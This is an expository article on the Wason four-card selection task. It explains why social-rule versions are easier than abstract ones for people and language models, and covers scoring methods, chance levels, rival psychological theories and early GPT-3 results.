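# Content effects in language-model reasoning: why social-rule problems may be easier than abstract ones

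## The four-card task and how a language model is scored on it

The selection task, also called the four-card problem, is a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. The solver sees four cards and a rule, and must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule. Psychologists have used the puzzle ever since to study how people reason. More recently, computer scientists have begun giving it to language models, programs that learn from a large body of text (the training corpus) to predict which word comes next.

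In the classic version, all four cards pair a letter with a number, one on each side. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

In another version, each card stands for a person in a bar, with the person's drink on one side and their age on the other. The visible sides show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be 21 or older. The task is to decide which cards you must turn over to find out whether everyone is following the rule.

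The correct cards are D and 7 in the letter version and beer and 16 in the bar version. Both rules have the form "if p then q", and the correct cards are in the same two positions, yet people rarely solve the letter version and mostly solve the bar version. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that language models also do better on everyday rules than on arbitrary ones. Such a difference is called a content effect, meaning that reasoning accuracy changes with what a problem is about while its logical form stays the same. Familiarity is a likely explanation, since a training corpus presumably mentions drinking ages often but rarely includes rules that tie D to 3, outside copies of the puzzle.

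### Which cards can expose a violation

Logicians call the "if" part of such a rule the antecedent (p) and the "then" part the consequent (q). On the standard reading, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. A card needs to be turned over only if its hidden side could complete that combination.

The D card shows p. A 3 on its back fits the rule and any other number breaks it, so the solver has to turn the card over. This inference is modus ponens, which derives q from "if p then q" and p.

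The F card shows not-p. The rule covers only cards with a D, so the F card can have any number on its back. Turning it over amounts to inferring "no 3" from "no D", a fallacy called denying the antecedent.

The 3 shows q, and it is the tempting card. Turning it over cannot reveal a violation, because a D would fit the rule and the rule does not apply to a card with an F. Someone who picks the 3 has swapped the rule for its converse, "if there is a 3, then there is a D", which does not follow from it. The mistake is easy to see with the drinking rule, whose converse would be that everyone 21 or older drinks alcohol, since nobody thinks a 25-year-old with a soda has done anything wrong.

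The remaining card, the 7, shows not-q. The solver must turn it over because a D on its back would break the rule. This inference is modus tollens, which concludes not-p from "if p then q" and not-q. The corresponding rule is the contrapositive, "if there is no 3, then there is no D", which is true exactly when the original rule is true. In the bar version, the solver must check what the 16-year-old is drinking.

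Some people take "if" to mean "if and only if". A 3 without a D then also breaks the rule, so any of the four cards could break it and the solver should turn them all. The popular answer of D and 3 is therefore wrong under either reading.

### Kinds of rule

The D rule is descriptive, meaning that it states how things are and may be true or false. One counterexample refutes it. A deontic rule states what must, may or must not be done. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". A nurse who stays bare-handed after a spill breaks that rule without making it false. The two opening puzzles therefore differ slightly, since one tests whether a rule is true and the other checks whether anyone has broken a rule, but the same two cards are the right choice in both.

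An abstract rule links things with no meaningful connection. For example, one rule written by Lampinen and colleagues links a plural word on one side of a card to a positive emotion on the other. A social rule governs human behaviour, such as "if you finish the coffee, you make the next pot", and need not contain a word like "must". A familiar rule links things that go together in ordinary life, such as laptops and plastic keyboards.

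These labels cross. Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, wrote problems for all four combinations of social or non-social with familiar or unfamiliar:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Social | If the customer is over 25 they can drive a rental car | If the customer is over 25 they must be in elementary school |
| Non-social | If the equipment is a laptop then it must have a plastic keyboard | If the equipment is a laptop then it must have a grass keyboard |

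If a model does better on the drinking rule than on the D rule, the reason could be that the drinking rule is social, familiar or deontic. The comparison alone cannot separate these explanations, because the two rules differ in all three ways.

Researchers also classify rules differently. Lampinen and colleagues contrast "realistic" with "arbitrary" rules. Their realistic set includes rules about hospital qualifications and about flowers that need fertilizer, so the rules are familiar but only some are social. Abe and colleagues call a rule deontic if it uses "must", "need to" or "not allowed" and regulates an action. Their descriptive rules all pair things arbitrarily, so they are also abstract. Wording alone is a poor guide to whether a rule is deontic, since the laptop rule and the abstract rules in Lampinen and colleagues' test set contain "must" but regulate nobody.

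Permission rules cause a further difficulty. Abe and colleagues give the example of a rule that if a lamp is on, a visitor is allowed to enter the room. No card can expose a violation of this rule, because a visitor who stays outside while the lamp is on has not broken it, and the rule as worded does not forbid entry when the lamp is off. Abe and colleagues therefore left permissions out of their problems.

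The rental-car rule in the table is also a permission. Seals and Shalin's cards for it show a 27-year-old, a 15-year-old, someone driving a rental car and someone riding the bus. Most readers will assume that younger customers may not drive a rental car, and will want to check the 15-year-old and the driver, which are the not-p and q cards. The usual answer key, p and not-q, selects the 27-year-old and the bus rider, neither of whom could be breaking any rule. A grader who applied that key to a rule worded this way would mark the sensible answer wrong.

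### How a model gives its answer

The simplest method is to have the model write its answer. Abe and colleagues number the cards from 1 to 4 and instruct the model to reply with zero or more of the numbers and nothing else. They score replies by exact match, so a reply is correct only if it contains all the right cards and no others. A model gets no credit for naming only the p card or for adding a third card to the correct two.

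The other method uses the model's probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A researcher can therefore write out the possible answers in advance, place each one after the question, and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to find how likely the model is to give that answer. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. Lampinen and colleagues did this with whole sentences that each name two cards to flip. They wrote one sentence for each pair of cards in each order, twelve in all, and the model scored each one without seeing the others.

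*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this cloze scoring and contrasts it with lettered scoring, in which the prompt labels the options A, B and so on and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters. Both methods are common.

A researcher's choice of method depends partly on access to the model. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, compared probabilities for models with downloadable weights and used written answers for closed models, whose probabilities were unavailable. Lampinen and colleagues could score OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct only because they ran their tests in the short period when the company allowed it. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, need to generate text, because scoring an answer straight after the question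 would skip those steps.

Raw probabilities can rank a wrong option above the right one because its wording is more common. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, where the only sensible option listed is "Whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a sensible answer that is not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is rare in print, so it gets a low probability, and a more common phrase on the list can score higher. Longer options also tend to score lower, because each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities.

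Their remedy is domain conditional pointwise mutual information, or DC-PMI. It divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, the baseline:

score(answer) = P(answer given question) / P(answer given baseline)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. In the selection-task experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, the baseline prompt is the general instructions followed by "Answer:", without the question. So the score measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, which might already be high without it.

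This example uses invented numbers for three of the six possible pairs in the bar puzzle. Suppose "25" appears in print more often than "16", so the model gives it a higher probability even without a question.

| Answer | P(answer given question) | P(answer given baseline) | DC-PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer and 25 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 2 |
| beer and 16 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 6 |
| soda and 25 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1 |

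"Beer and 25", the converse error, has the highest raw probability. But the question only doubled the probability of that answer, while it multiplied the probability of "beer and 16" by six, so DC-PMI picks the correct pair.

Researchers often subtract log-probabilities instead of dividing probabilities, which ranks the answers in the same order. Lampinen and colleagues print their formula as a plain subtraction of two likelihoods, which matches the ratio's ranking only if the terms are log-probabilities. Subtracting the raw probabilities above gives 0.006 for "beer and 25" and 0.005 for "beer and 16", so the wrong answer again scores higher.

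Holtzman and colleagues compared the DC-PMI correction with other scoring rules on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, and it came first or tied for first on between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the size of the GPT-3 model. It did not help consistently on some sets, including yes-or-no questions about a passage. It can also remove the effect a researcher wants to measure. Lampinen and colleagues dropped it for a separate task in which the model completed a sentence with a believable or an unbelievable ending, because they were studying the model's prior leaning towards believable endings.

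A model's accuracy on the selection task depends partly on the scoring method, but the direction of the content effect seems to depend on it less. When Lampinen and colleagues switched back to raw probabilities, some models got worse, and one rose above 75% accuracy on every kind of rule. Every model that performed above chance still did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. Seals and Shalin also tried both methods, and report lower accuracy with raw probabilities but a similar pattern across conditions.

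### Chance levels and comparisons between studies

Four cards make six different pairs. If the solver must choose exactly two cards, as in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues and of Seals and Shalin, a random guess is right one time in six, or about 17% of the time. If the solver may choose any number of cards, as in the problems of Abe and colleagues, each card is either chosen or not. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible answers, including choosing none, and a random guess is right about 6% of the time. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) has a puzzle with seven cards and no fixed number to choose, which gives 128 possible answers, so a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

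An accuracy of 20% is thus barely above chance when the solver must pick two cards, but more than three times chance when the solver may pick any subset. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give the standard formula for rescaling accuracy to correct for this, (y − b) / (1 − b), where y is the accuracy and b the chance level, with anything below chance set to zero. Chance-level accuracy then scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0.40 in the first format and 0.47 in the second.

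Rescaling doesn't make the formats equivalent. A model that has mastered only modus ponens would always turn the p card and guess about the rest. If it must pick two cards, it has three candidates for the second and is right a third of the time. If it may pick any subset, it has eight ways to treat the other three cards and is right an eighth of the time. After rescaling, the scores are 0.20 and 0.07, even though the model understands the task equally well in both formats. The instruction to pick two cards reveals that the answer has two cards, and rescaling doesn't remove that advantage.

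Differences of this kind can overturn conclusions. Qian and colleagues evaluated six Norwegian language models under two reasonable set-ups, which differed in how they rescaled, averaged and scored the results and in whether the model saw the answer options. The two set-ups produced largely opposite rankings. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compares five ways of reading off a model's choice, including free generation and scoring answer strings or labels, and finds that predictions vary with the method.

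On the selection task, then, a score of 30% in one study and 60% in another may reflect no difference between the models. The gap between social and abstract rules within a single study is safer to interpret because the models, format and scoring stay fixed, but its size still depends on the format. Suppose the imaginary model above solves every social rule but relies on modus ponens and guessing for abstract ones. Its content effect is 67 percentage points when it must pick two cards and 88 points when it may pick any number.

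## What people do on social and abstract rules, and the rival explanations

People rarely solve the letter-and-number version of the selection task, and most make one of two errors. Wason published experiments on it in 1968 and 1969. *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) pooled the choices of 128 students from four early studies. Of these, 59 turned over p and q (D and 3 in the rule above), 42 turned over only D, and five chose the correct pair, D and 7. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) put the usual success rate higher, at around 10%.

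Most people can evidently recognise a counterexample when they see one, but they don't look for one. Wason and Shapiro had 24 students practise on 24 cards before attempting the task, with the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Half of the students turned over each card and said whether it made the rule true, made it false or was irrelevant. About 1.4% of their judgements were wrong, yet only 2 of the 12 then chose the correct cards. The other 12 had to imagine a hidden side that would make the rule true or false, and 5 of them succeeded, but the groups are too small for that difference to mean much.

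### Matching bias and confirmation bias

Wason thought that people were trying to verify the rule, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. They turn over the D and the 3 because a D with a 3 behind it would support the rule. Jonathan Evans suggested a simpler habit, matching bias, in which people choose the cards that the rule names and overlook any "not" in it. Both habits lead people to choose D and 3 on the original rule, so those choices fit either explanation.

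Negated rules can. Consider "if there is a D on one side, there is not a 3 on the other". Only a D with a 3 breaks this rule, so the correct cards are D and 3. Someone who wants to confirm the rule would turn over D and 7, because a D with a 7 fits it. Someone who is matching would turn over D and 3, as before, and would get the right answer by accident. The same reasoning gives predictions for all four ways of placing a "not" (the cards are still D, F, 3 and 7):

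| Rule | Correct | Confirmation bias | Matching bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| If D, then 3 | D and 7 | D and 3 | D and 3 |
| If D, then not 3 | D and 3 | D and 7 | D and 3 |
| If not D, then 3 | F and 7 | F and 3 | D and 3 |
| If not D, then not 3 | F and 3 | F and 7 | D and 3 |

Evans tested rules with a negated consequent in 1972, and Sperber and colleagues report that about 60% of people solved them. Matching bias fits this result. Confirmation bias predicts that people would do badly, since it should steer them away from the 3, and if people were working through the logic, the extra "not" ought to make the problem harder. A high score on this kind of rule is therefore poor evidence of logical reasoning.

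Evans, Ball and Brooks (1987), in *Attentional bias and decision order in a reasoning task*, developed the idea into the hypothesis that the wording of the rule draws attention to some cards by making their visible sides look relevant, and that people choose those cards without analysing what might be on the back. People talk about the hidden sides when researchers ask them to think aloud, but Evans and Ball (2010), in *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, describe the view that this talk only justifies choosing cards that had already drawn the person's attention.

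Matching cannot be the full explanation, because it does not account for the 42 students who chose the D alone or for the effect of content. The drinking rule mentions alcohol and being 21 or older, so a person who only matched would check the beer drinker and the 25-year-old. Most people check the 16-year-old instead of the 25-year-old.

### Realistic content sometimes helps

Wason and Shapiro's second experiment was the first sign that content matters. Sixteen students judged one of the experimenter's claims about four of her journeys, such as "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car". The cards showed Manchester, Leeds, car and train. Ten students chose correctly, compared with two of the sixteen other students who had the letter-and-number rule.

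This rule is descriptive and only partly realistic. Everyone knew the cities and vehicles, but nothing in ordinary life ties Manchester to cars and Leeds to trains, and Wason and Shapiro rotated the pairings so that any preconceptions would cancel out. They suggested that the rule might help because its words are concrete, because travelling is a concrete relation, or because the four journeys form a single situation. They proposed separating these explanations with other rules, such as one that pairs iron with apple or one about travelling to K by 3.

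In 1972 Philip Johnson-Laird, Paolo Legrenzi and Maria Legrenzi found that British subjects did well on a problem using a postal rule, that a sealed letter must carry a more expensive stamp. Britain then had a cheaper rate for unsealed mail, as Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* explains. The result seemed to show that concrete material made people more logical.

Later experiments failed to reproduce the effect. Ken Manktelow and Evans ran five, published as *Facilitation of reasoning by realism* (1979), and realistic rules did not help in any of them. One of their rules was "If I eat haddock, then I drink gin." In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox at the University of Florida could not reproduce either the journey result or the postal result with American students, but they found another rule that did help. They asked students to imagine being a police officer who has to make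 sure that anyone drinking beer is over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old, and about three quarters of the students solved the problem.

### Remembered counterexamples

Griggs and Cox proposed that people do well when the problem reminds them of a case that broke the rule. Students have seen teenagers drinking beer or have done so themselves. They have not seen a card with a D on the front and a 7 on the back, and few of them have strong memories about haddock and gin. On this account, people can answer from memory without reasoning about the rule.

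The postal rule is the best evidence that experience helps, because the wording and logic stay the same while the readers' experience differs. Britons who had used the two postal rates did well. When Griggs and Cox gave the rule to Americans, who had never paid extra to seal an envelope, about 4% chose p and not-q. Griggs and Cox explained the journey results similarly, supposing that students in London had travelled to Leeds and Manchester more often than students in Plymouth, where the effect failed to appear. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

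The evolutionary psychologist Leda Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tested the idea with rules that no student could have met before, such as that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. The same rule appeared in two stories. In one, it was a social contract, because cassava root was a rationed benefit that a man had to earn and the tattoo was the requirement. In the other, it described where people happened to live and what food was available there. Each student also solved a problem with a transport rule, like Wason and Shapiro's, and one with an abstract rule. Each experiment had 24 Harvard undergraduates. The social contract was a law in Experiment 1 and a private bargain in Experiment 2.

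| Problem | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar descriptive rule | 21% | 25% |
| Familiar descriptive rule (transport) | 46% | 38% |
| Abstract rule | 25% | 29% |

These are the percentages who chose p and not-q. Students did as well on the cassava-root rule as a similar Harvard group had done on the drinking-age rule (78%). Specific memories cannot explain that result, because none of the students could remember a man who ate cassava root without a tattoo. Such memories may still explain why more students solved the transport rule (38% to 58% across the four experiments Cosmides ran with these problems) than the abstract rule (12% to 33%). Cosmides points out that an effect of this size will be statistically significant in some samples of 24 people but not in others. That may be the only reason that studies of realistic content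 produced contradictory results for years.

Cosmides also tallied the results of earlier experiments. Of 19 experiments with realistic rules that were not social contracts, 3 found a substantial effect, 2 found a weak one and 14 found none. All 16 experiments with ordinary social contracts found a substantial effect, though 10 were replications by Griggs and Cox.

Familiarity may still explain the results in a more general way. People may never have seen the cassava rule, but they have dealt with hundreds of bargains, tickets, fees and age limits, and may have learned a general pattern from them. Cosmides concedes that the experiments do not test whether the ability is innate or learned. For language models, this general version of the familiarity hypothesis is the hardest to rule out, because a rule made of strange words can still have a very common structure.

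### Permission and obligation schemas

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a theory of this general kind in 1985. They argued that people learn sets of rules, which they called pragmatic reasoning schemas, from repeated experience with kinds of situation. The schema for permission covers any case where someone must meet a precondition before taking an action. It has four parts:

1. Anyone who takes the action must meet the precondition.
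2. Anyone who does not take the action need not meet it.
3. Anyone who meets the precondition may take the action.
4. Anyone who does not meet the precondition must not take the action.

In the bar problem, a person checks the beer drinker because of part 1 and the 16-year-old because of part 4. Parts 2 and 3 cover only what people may do or need not do, so the soda drinker and the 25-year-old cannot be breaking the rule. The person therefore chooses p and not-q without using modus tollens.

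Cheng and Holyoak tested the theory with a rule that had no concrete content. Students played an authority checking a regulation under which a person must satisfy precondition P before taking action A. About 61% chose correctly, compared with 19% for a rule linking the letter A and the number 4 on a card. In another experiment, the researchers used a postal rule and an immigration rule, with or without a sentence or two explaining the rule's purpose. Between 85% and 90% of students solved the versions with an explanation, and 55% to 60% solved those without one.

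Cosmides's main objection to this evidence was that every rule Cheng and Holyoak tested was also a social contract. Requiring someone to meet a precondition before being permitted to do something already suggests a benefit and something owed in return. She also objected that the rule was stated twice, in different words, in the permission problem but only once in the letter-and-number problem. Students in the two-rule experiment could also go back and change their answers, so solving one problem may have helped with the other.

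Cosmides tested permission rules that gave no benefit. One rule, that a student assigned to Grover High School must live in Grover City, appeared in two stories. In the social contract story, Grover High was the better school and living in Grover City carried a cost. In the other, the schools were equally good and the rule existed so that the Board of Education could work out how many teachers to send to each. About 75% of Stanford students solved the social contract version and 30% solved the administrative one. When Cosmides repeated the comparison with cassava root and a second invented rule, the figures were 80% and 45%. Giving the administrative rule a purpose did not help. In a further test with 20 students, 20% solved it without a purpose and 15% with one.

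Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, made the comparison tighter in 2010. They invented a tribe whose elders require people to wear a red rock on the ankle in certain circumstances. Each student saw one rule, with 25 students per rule:

| When a person must wear the red rock | Correct |
|---|---|
| When going out at night | 80% |
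| When staying home at night | 52% |
| When taking out the garbage | 44% |
| When taking out the garbage, which the tribe considers dangerous | 72% |

All of these are permission rules, and the first two differ by only a couple of words. Cosmides and colleagues argue that only going out at night counts as a benefit to a student, so only that rule looks like a social contract. They found a similar decline in success rates with department store rules. About 72% solved the problem when the rule required a manager to sign for sales over $30, 48% when it required a manager to sign blue inventory forms, and 32% when it specified where to file the blue forms.

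These results count against a schema that covers all permissions equally. Permission may still matter, since success rates of 44% to 52% are well above the usual 10% with letters and numbers, though the students and the stories also differ. The dangerous-garbage rule is also awkward for Cosmides and colleagues. Nobody gains anything by taking out dangerous garbage, so there is no cheating to detect, yet most people solved the problem. Cheng and Holyoak took such precaution rules as support for a general permission schema. Cosmides and colleagues reply that people have a separate mechanism for hazards. They cite brain imaging, and evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchange while leaving reasoning about precautions intact. This may be right, but it requires two special mechanisms where Cheng and Holyoak needed one.

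### Cheater detection

Cosmides argued that natural selection has given people a specialised procedure for finding cheaters, because trading favours is only worthwhile if you can spot people who don't return them. A cheater is anyone who takes a benefit without meeting its requirement. The procedure looks for the "benefit taken" and "requirement not met" cards, regardless of which is p or q.

The switched rule is the clearest test of this. Exchanging the two halves of the cassava law gives "if a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". In the story, cassava is still the benefit and the tattoo is still the requirement, so the cheater is still the man who eats cassava without a tattoo.

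| Card | Original rule | Switched rule | Could he be cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava root | p | q | Yes |
| Eats something else | not-p | not-q | No |
| Has a tattoo | q | p | No |
| Has no tattoo | not-q | not-p | Yes |

The logically correct choice for both rules is p and not-q, which on the switched rule means the tattooed man and the man who eats something else. A person looking for cheaters would instead choose not-p and q. In Cosmides's experiment that presented the rule as a law, 67% chose not-p and q and only 4% chose p and not-q. When the rule was a private bargain, the figures were 75% and 0%. People rarely choose not-p and q on other versions of the task. When a story presented the switched rule as merely a description, 4% of students chose that pair in one experiment and none did in the other.

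Social contracts don't make people better at logic. The students Cosmides tested gave the logical answer when it was also the sensible one, but not otherwise. The rental-car rule from Seals and Shalin raises the same problem for anyone scoring a model.

The switched result may have a more ordinary explanation. In a story where cassava is a privilege, "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root" naturally means that he *may* eat it. Cosmides agrees that readers supply the missing "may". With it, the rule has the form of part 3 of Cheng and Holyoak's schema, and parts 1 and 4 then pick out the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo. To separate the theories, Cosmides switched the administrative rules as well. About 65% chose not-p and q for the school contract, and nobody did for the administrative school rule. In the invented culture, the figures were 80% for the contract and 10% for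 the administrative rule. This favours cheater detection, unless students read the switched administrative rule as an order ("students who live in Grover City must go to Grover High") rather than a permission. Cosmides discusses this possibility and argues that a theory that cannot predict which reading people will adopt is too loose.

The 2010 paper may have the most striking evidence. Cosmides and colleagues used the same school rule in every version and changed only the story about the volunteers who processed the forms. In some versions the volunteers were mothers whose children were about to enter high school, and in others they had no children in school. Some meant to break the rule, while others might have made innocent mistakes. In some versions code numbers hid the children's identities, which made cheating difficult. The study had about 350 students in eight conditions. When the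 volunteers had a motive, an intention and an opportunity to cheat, 64% of students chose the correct cards. The average was 46% when one of these was missing and 26% when only one was present.

The rule was the same throughout, and so was the harm to the school board whenever a child got a place by mistake. The results are therefore hard to explain with a theory about permission in general, or with a theory that people are good at spotting whatever costs somebody money. Cosmides and colleagues argue that people don't simply put in less effort when they expect only clerical errors, because they find accidental violations of precaution rules as easily as deliberate ones.

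None of this settles where the procedure comes from. Cosmides and colleagues cite good performance by three- and four-year-olds and by the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Both findings fit an evolved mechanism, but small children everywhere also get a lot of practice with conditional permission. A language model has no evolutionary history of exchange, so if one handled social contracts especially well, the ability would have to come from its training.

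### Are the two versions the same task?

Some critics think all of these theories explain a comparison that researchers should not have made. Sperber and colleagues, who credit the point to Manktelow and David Over among others, note that the descriptive and deontic versions differ logically. In the descriptive version people test whether the rule is true, while in the deontic version the rule is in force whatever the cards show.

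The difference between the two versions matters when you turn the cards over one at a time, even though the correct cards are the same in both.

In the letter version, whether you need to turn over the 7 depends on what is behind the D. If it is a 5, the rule is false and the 7 no longer matters. If it is a 3, you still need to check the 7. Yet the task requires you to choose every card before turning any of them over. In the bar version, each customer is a separate case. If the beer drinker turns out to be 17, you still have to check the 16-year-old, who may be drinking beer as well. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen emphasized this difference, arguing that the descriptive (letter) version is harder partly because it raises questions that the deontic (bar) version never does, such as whether one exception is enough to make the rule false.

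The descriptive version also punishes a strategy that is quite good at finding out whether a rule is true. Sperber and colleagues work out what happens if you turn over only the D, and call the rule true unless the D refutes it. Let a be the chance that the D hides a number other than 3, and b the chance that the 7 hides a D. You go wrong only if the D is fine and the 7 is not, so

P(wrong) = (1 − a) × b

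If a and b are both one half, you are wrong a quarter of the time, and you never do worse than that when they are equal. More than 90% of people include the p card, so most of them have chosen evidence that would usually give the right verdict on the rule. They are still marked wrong unless they choose every card that could matter and no others. In the bar version, checking only the beer drinker may leave an underage drinker undetected.

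Wason and Shapiro suspected that some students treated the four cards as a sample from a larger set and reasoned as a scientist might. To find out whether all ravens are black, for example, it makes more sense to look at ravens than at things that are not black.

Jerry Fodor based his version of the objection on what each rule requires. "If you drink beer, you must be 21" requires beer drinkers to be 21, so a checker already knows to look for one who isn't. "If there is a D, there is a 3" requires nothing of any card, so the solver has to work backwards from the rule by modus tollens to see why the 7 matters. On this view, people do better on the drinking rule because it is an easier question, and they need no cheater detector to answer it. The anthropologist Scott Atran also objected to reading a cheater-detection module into the selection task. Griggs and Cox, whose drinking-age problem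 had prompted much of this debate, concluded in 1993 that anyone who wants to understand the original task should study that task directly.

Cosmides's 1989 data help show how much of the gap the objection explains, because all of the problems, including the descriptive ones, asked students to look for violations. Even the abstract problem used an office regulation, which required a school clerk to make sure that documents with a D rating carried the code 3. Students had to identify which documents might break the rule. Between 12% and 33% of them solved it, far below the 71% to 75% who solved the unfamiliar social contracts. In the ankle-rock and inventory-form problems, every rule is deontic, yet success ranges from 32% to 80%.

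Changing the question therefore probably explains some of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it. A fair test of social content has to ask the same question in both versions.

### Relevance

Sperber, Cara and Girotto also offer an explanation based on how people understand sentences, with no special procedure for permissions or cheaters. They propose that a listener draws consequences from what someone says, starting with the easiest, and stops when the result seems worth the effort. In the selection task, people then choose the cards that test the consequences they have drawn.

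The easiest inference from "if there is a D, there is a 3" is that the D card has a 3 on the back, and only the D card tests that. With a little more thought, people may infer that some cards have both a D and a 3, which would lead them to choose the D and the 3. To solve the puzzle, they must infer that no card has a D without a 3, and few people have a reason to go that far. This fits Wason's early data, in which 42 students chose the D, 59 chose the D and the 3, and 5 answered correctly.

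The drinking rule works differently because everyone already knows that some adults drink beer. The rule is interesting only for what it forbids, so people think first of an underage drinker. Evans's negated rule also fits this explanation, because "If there is a D, there is not a 3" mentions the forbidden combination, and most people look for it.

Sperber and colleagues predicted from this that, with the right rule and context, people should solve the task in any subject area, social or not. They report four experiments that support the prediction, all with descriptive rules. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, then tested the same rule both as a description and as a requirement. They found that either version could lead people towards p and q or towards p and not-q. If so, whether a rule is deontic matters less than what the context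 makes worth checking.

Cosmides and colleagues respond that their school rule had the same wording and meaning in all eight stories, yet performance fell from 64% to 26%. That refutes any account in which the rule's wording alone determines the answer. But relevance is also supposed to depend on context, which did change between stories. Their argument is stronger for the version in which officials have hidden the children's names and some mothers are getting round the safeguard anyway. The mothers' evasion would surely be the most relevant thing to discover, but only 46% of students solved this version.

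Another worry is that "relevant" can be stretched to fit any result. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, tried to replace relevance with a quantity. They proposed that people choose the cards they expect to reduce their uncertainty about the rule the most. If Ds and 3s are both rare, finding a D behind the 3 would be quite a coincidence unless the rule held, so turning over the 3 is reasonable.

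Relevance theorists also doubt that the selection task can decide between theories of reasoning. Sperber and Girotto argue in *Use or misuse of the selection task?* that comprehension largely determines which cards people choose, before any other mental ability can affect the choice. If so, a large gap in performance between two rules may show only that people understood the two texts differently.

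### What each explanation predicts

There are many more theories than these. The supplement to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, a meta-analysis by Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Johnson-Laird, summarises sixteen of them. The full analysis covers 228 experiments (Khemlani, 2018, *50 years of the selection task*), and an earlier version appeared as Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), *The Wason Selection Task*. Ragni and colleagues favour a theory with two processes. In the first, people intuitively picture an instance of the rule, a D with a 3, and select the cards that match the picture. In the second, they deliberately look for counterexamples and can correct their choice.

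An old experiment by Johnson-Laird and Wason supports the second half of this. People chose repeatedly between q and not-q, seeing what was on the back each time. Nearly everyone began with q, but they soon switched to not-q and stuck with it. Critics dispute how far the 228 experiments favour the theory. In their abstract, which *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reprints alongside a reply, they argue that the data do not determine the values in the proposed model and that the model often fails to fit the data.

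The meta-analysis does not establish which explanation of the content effect is correct. People could think of a counterexample because they remember a teenager who broke the rule, apply a permission schema, suspect cheating, or have a sense of what matters.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for four kinds of rule. The unfamiliar social rule is the most useful for telling the explanations apart, because the remembered-counterexamples explanation predicts failure there and the others mostly predict success. Distinguishing among the others takes finer comparisons, such as a social rule that offers no benefit for a cheater to take. The last row gives the percentages that Cosmides reports for Harvard students. Her unfamiliar social rule was a social contract, and her abstract rule was the office regulation.

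| Explanation | Familiar social (drinking age) | Unfamiliar social (cassava and tattoos) | Familiar non-social (transport) | Abstract (letters and numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered counterexamples | High | Low | Middling, depending on experience | Low |
| Permission schemas | High | High if the rule has a clear purpose | Low | Low |
| Cheater detection | High | High if someone could gain by cheating | Low | Low |
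| Deontic rules as a different task | High | High | Low | Low as a claim, high as a regulation |
| Relevance | High | High | Depends on context | Usually low |
| Cosmides's results | 78% | 71–75% | 38–58% | 12–33% |

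## Tests of language models on the published puzzles

The first researchers to give the selection task to language models mostly reused the psychologists' puzzles, word for word or with small changes. Such tests are easy to run and to compare with the human results, but they are the weakest evidence about the content effect because a training corpus probably contains the puzzles and their solutions. Most of the scores below belong to models that companies have since replaced, so they are mainly of historical interest.

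### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the abstract puzzle

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) treated OpenAI's GPT-3 as a participant in a psychology experiment and gave it twelve short problems from the literature. One was the selection task with the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The visible sides showed A, K, 4 and 7. GPT-3 chose A and 7, the correct answer, which few people give.

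Binz and Schulz then listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A and K. The order does not affect the logic, but GPT-3 answered A and K, although the K, a consonant, is irrelevant to the rule. In both answers GPT-3 chose the A and the last card listed, so the first answer may have been luck, though two prompts are too few to tell.

The prompt also contained a mistake: it described cards with a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, but then showed two letters. GPT-3 gave the standard answer anyway. A human reader might also overlook the mistake, but GPT-3 did something similar on another of the twelve problems. In the original, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and most people wrongly say that the ball costs ten cents. Binz and Schulz changed the text to say that the bat costs $1.00 more than *the bat*, which makes no sense, and GPT-3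 still answered ten cents. It seems to have responded to the general look of a famous puzzle.

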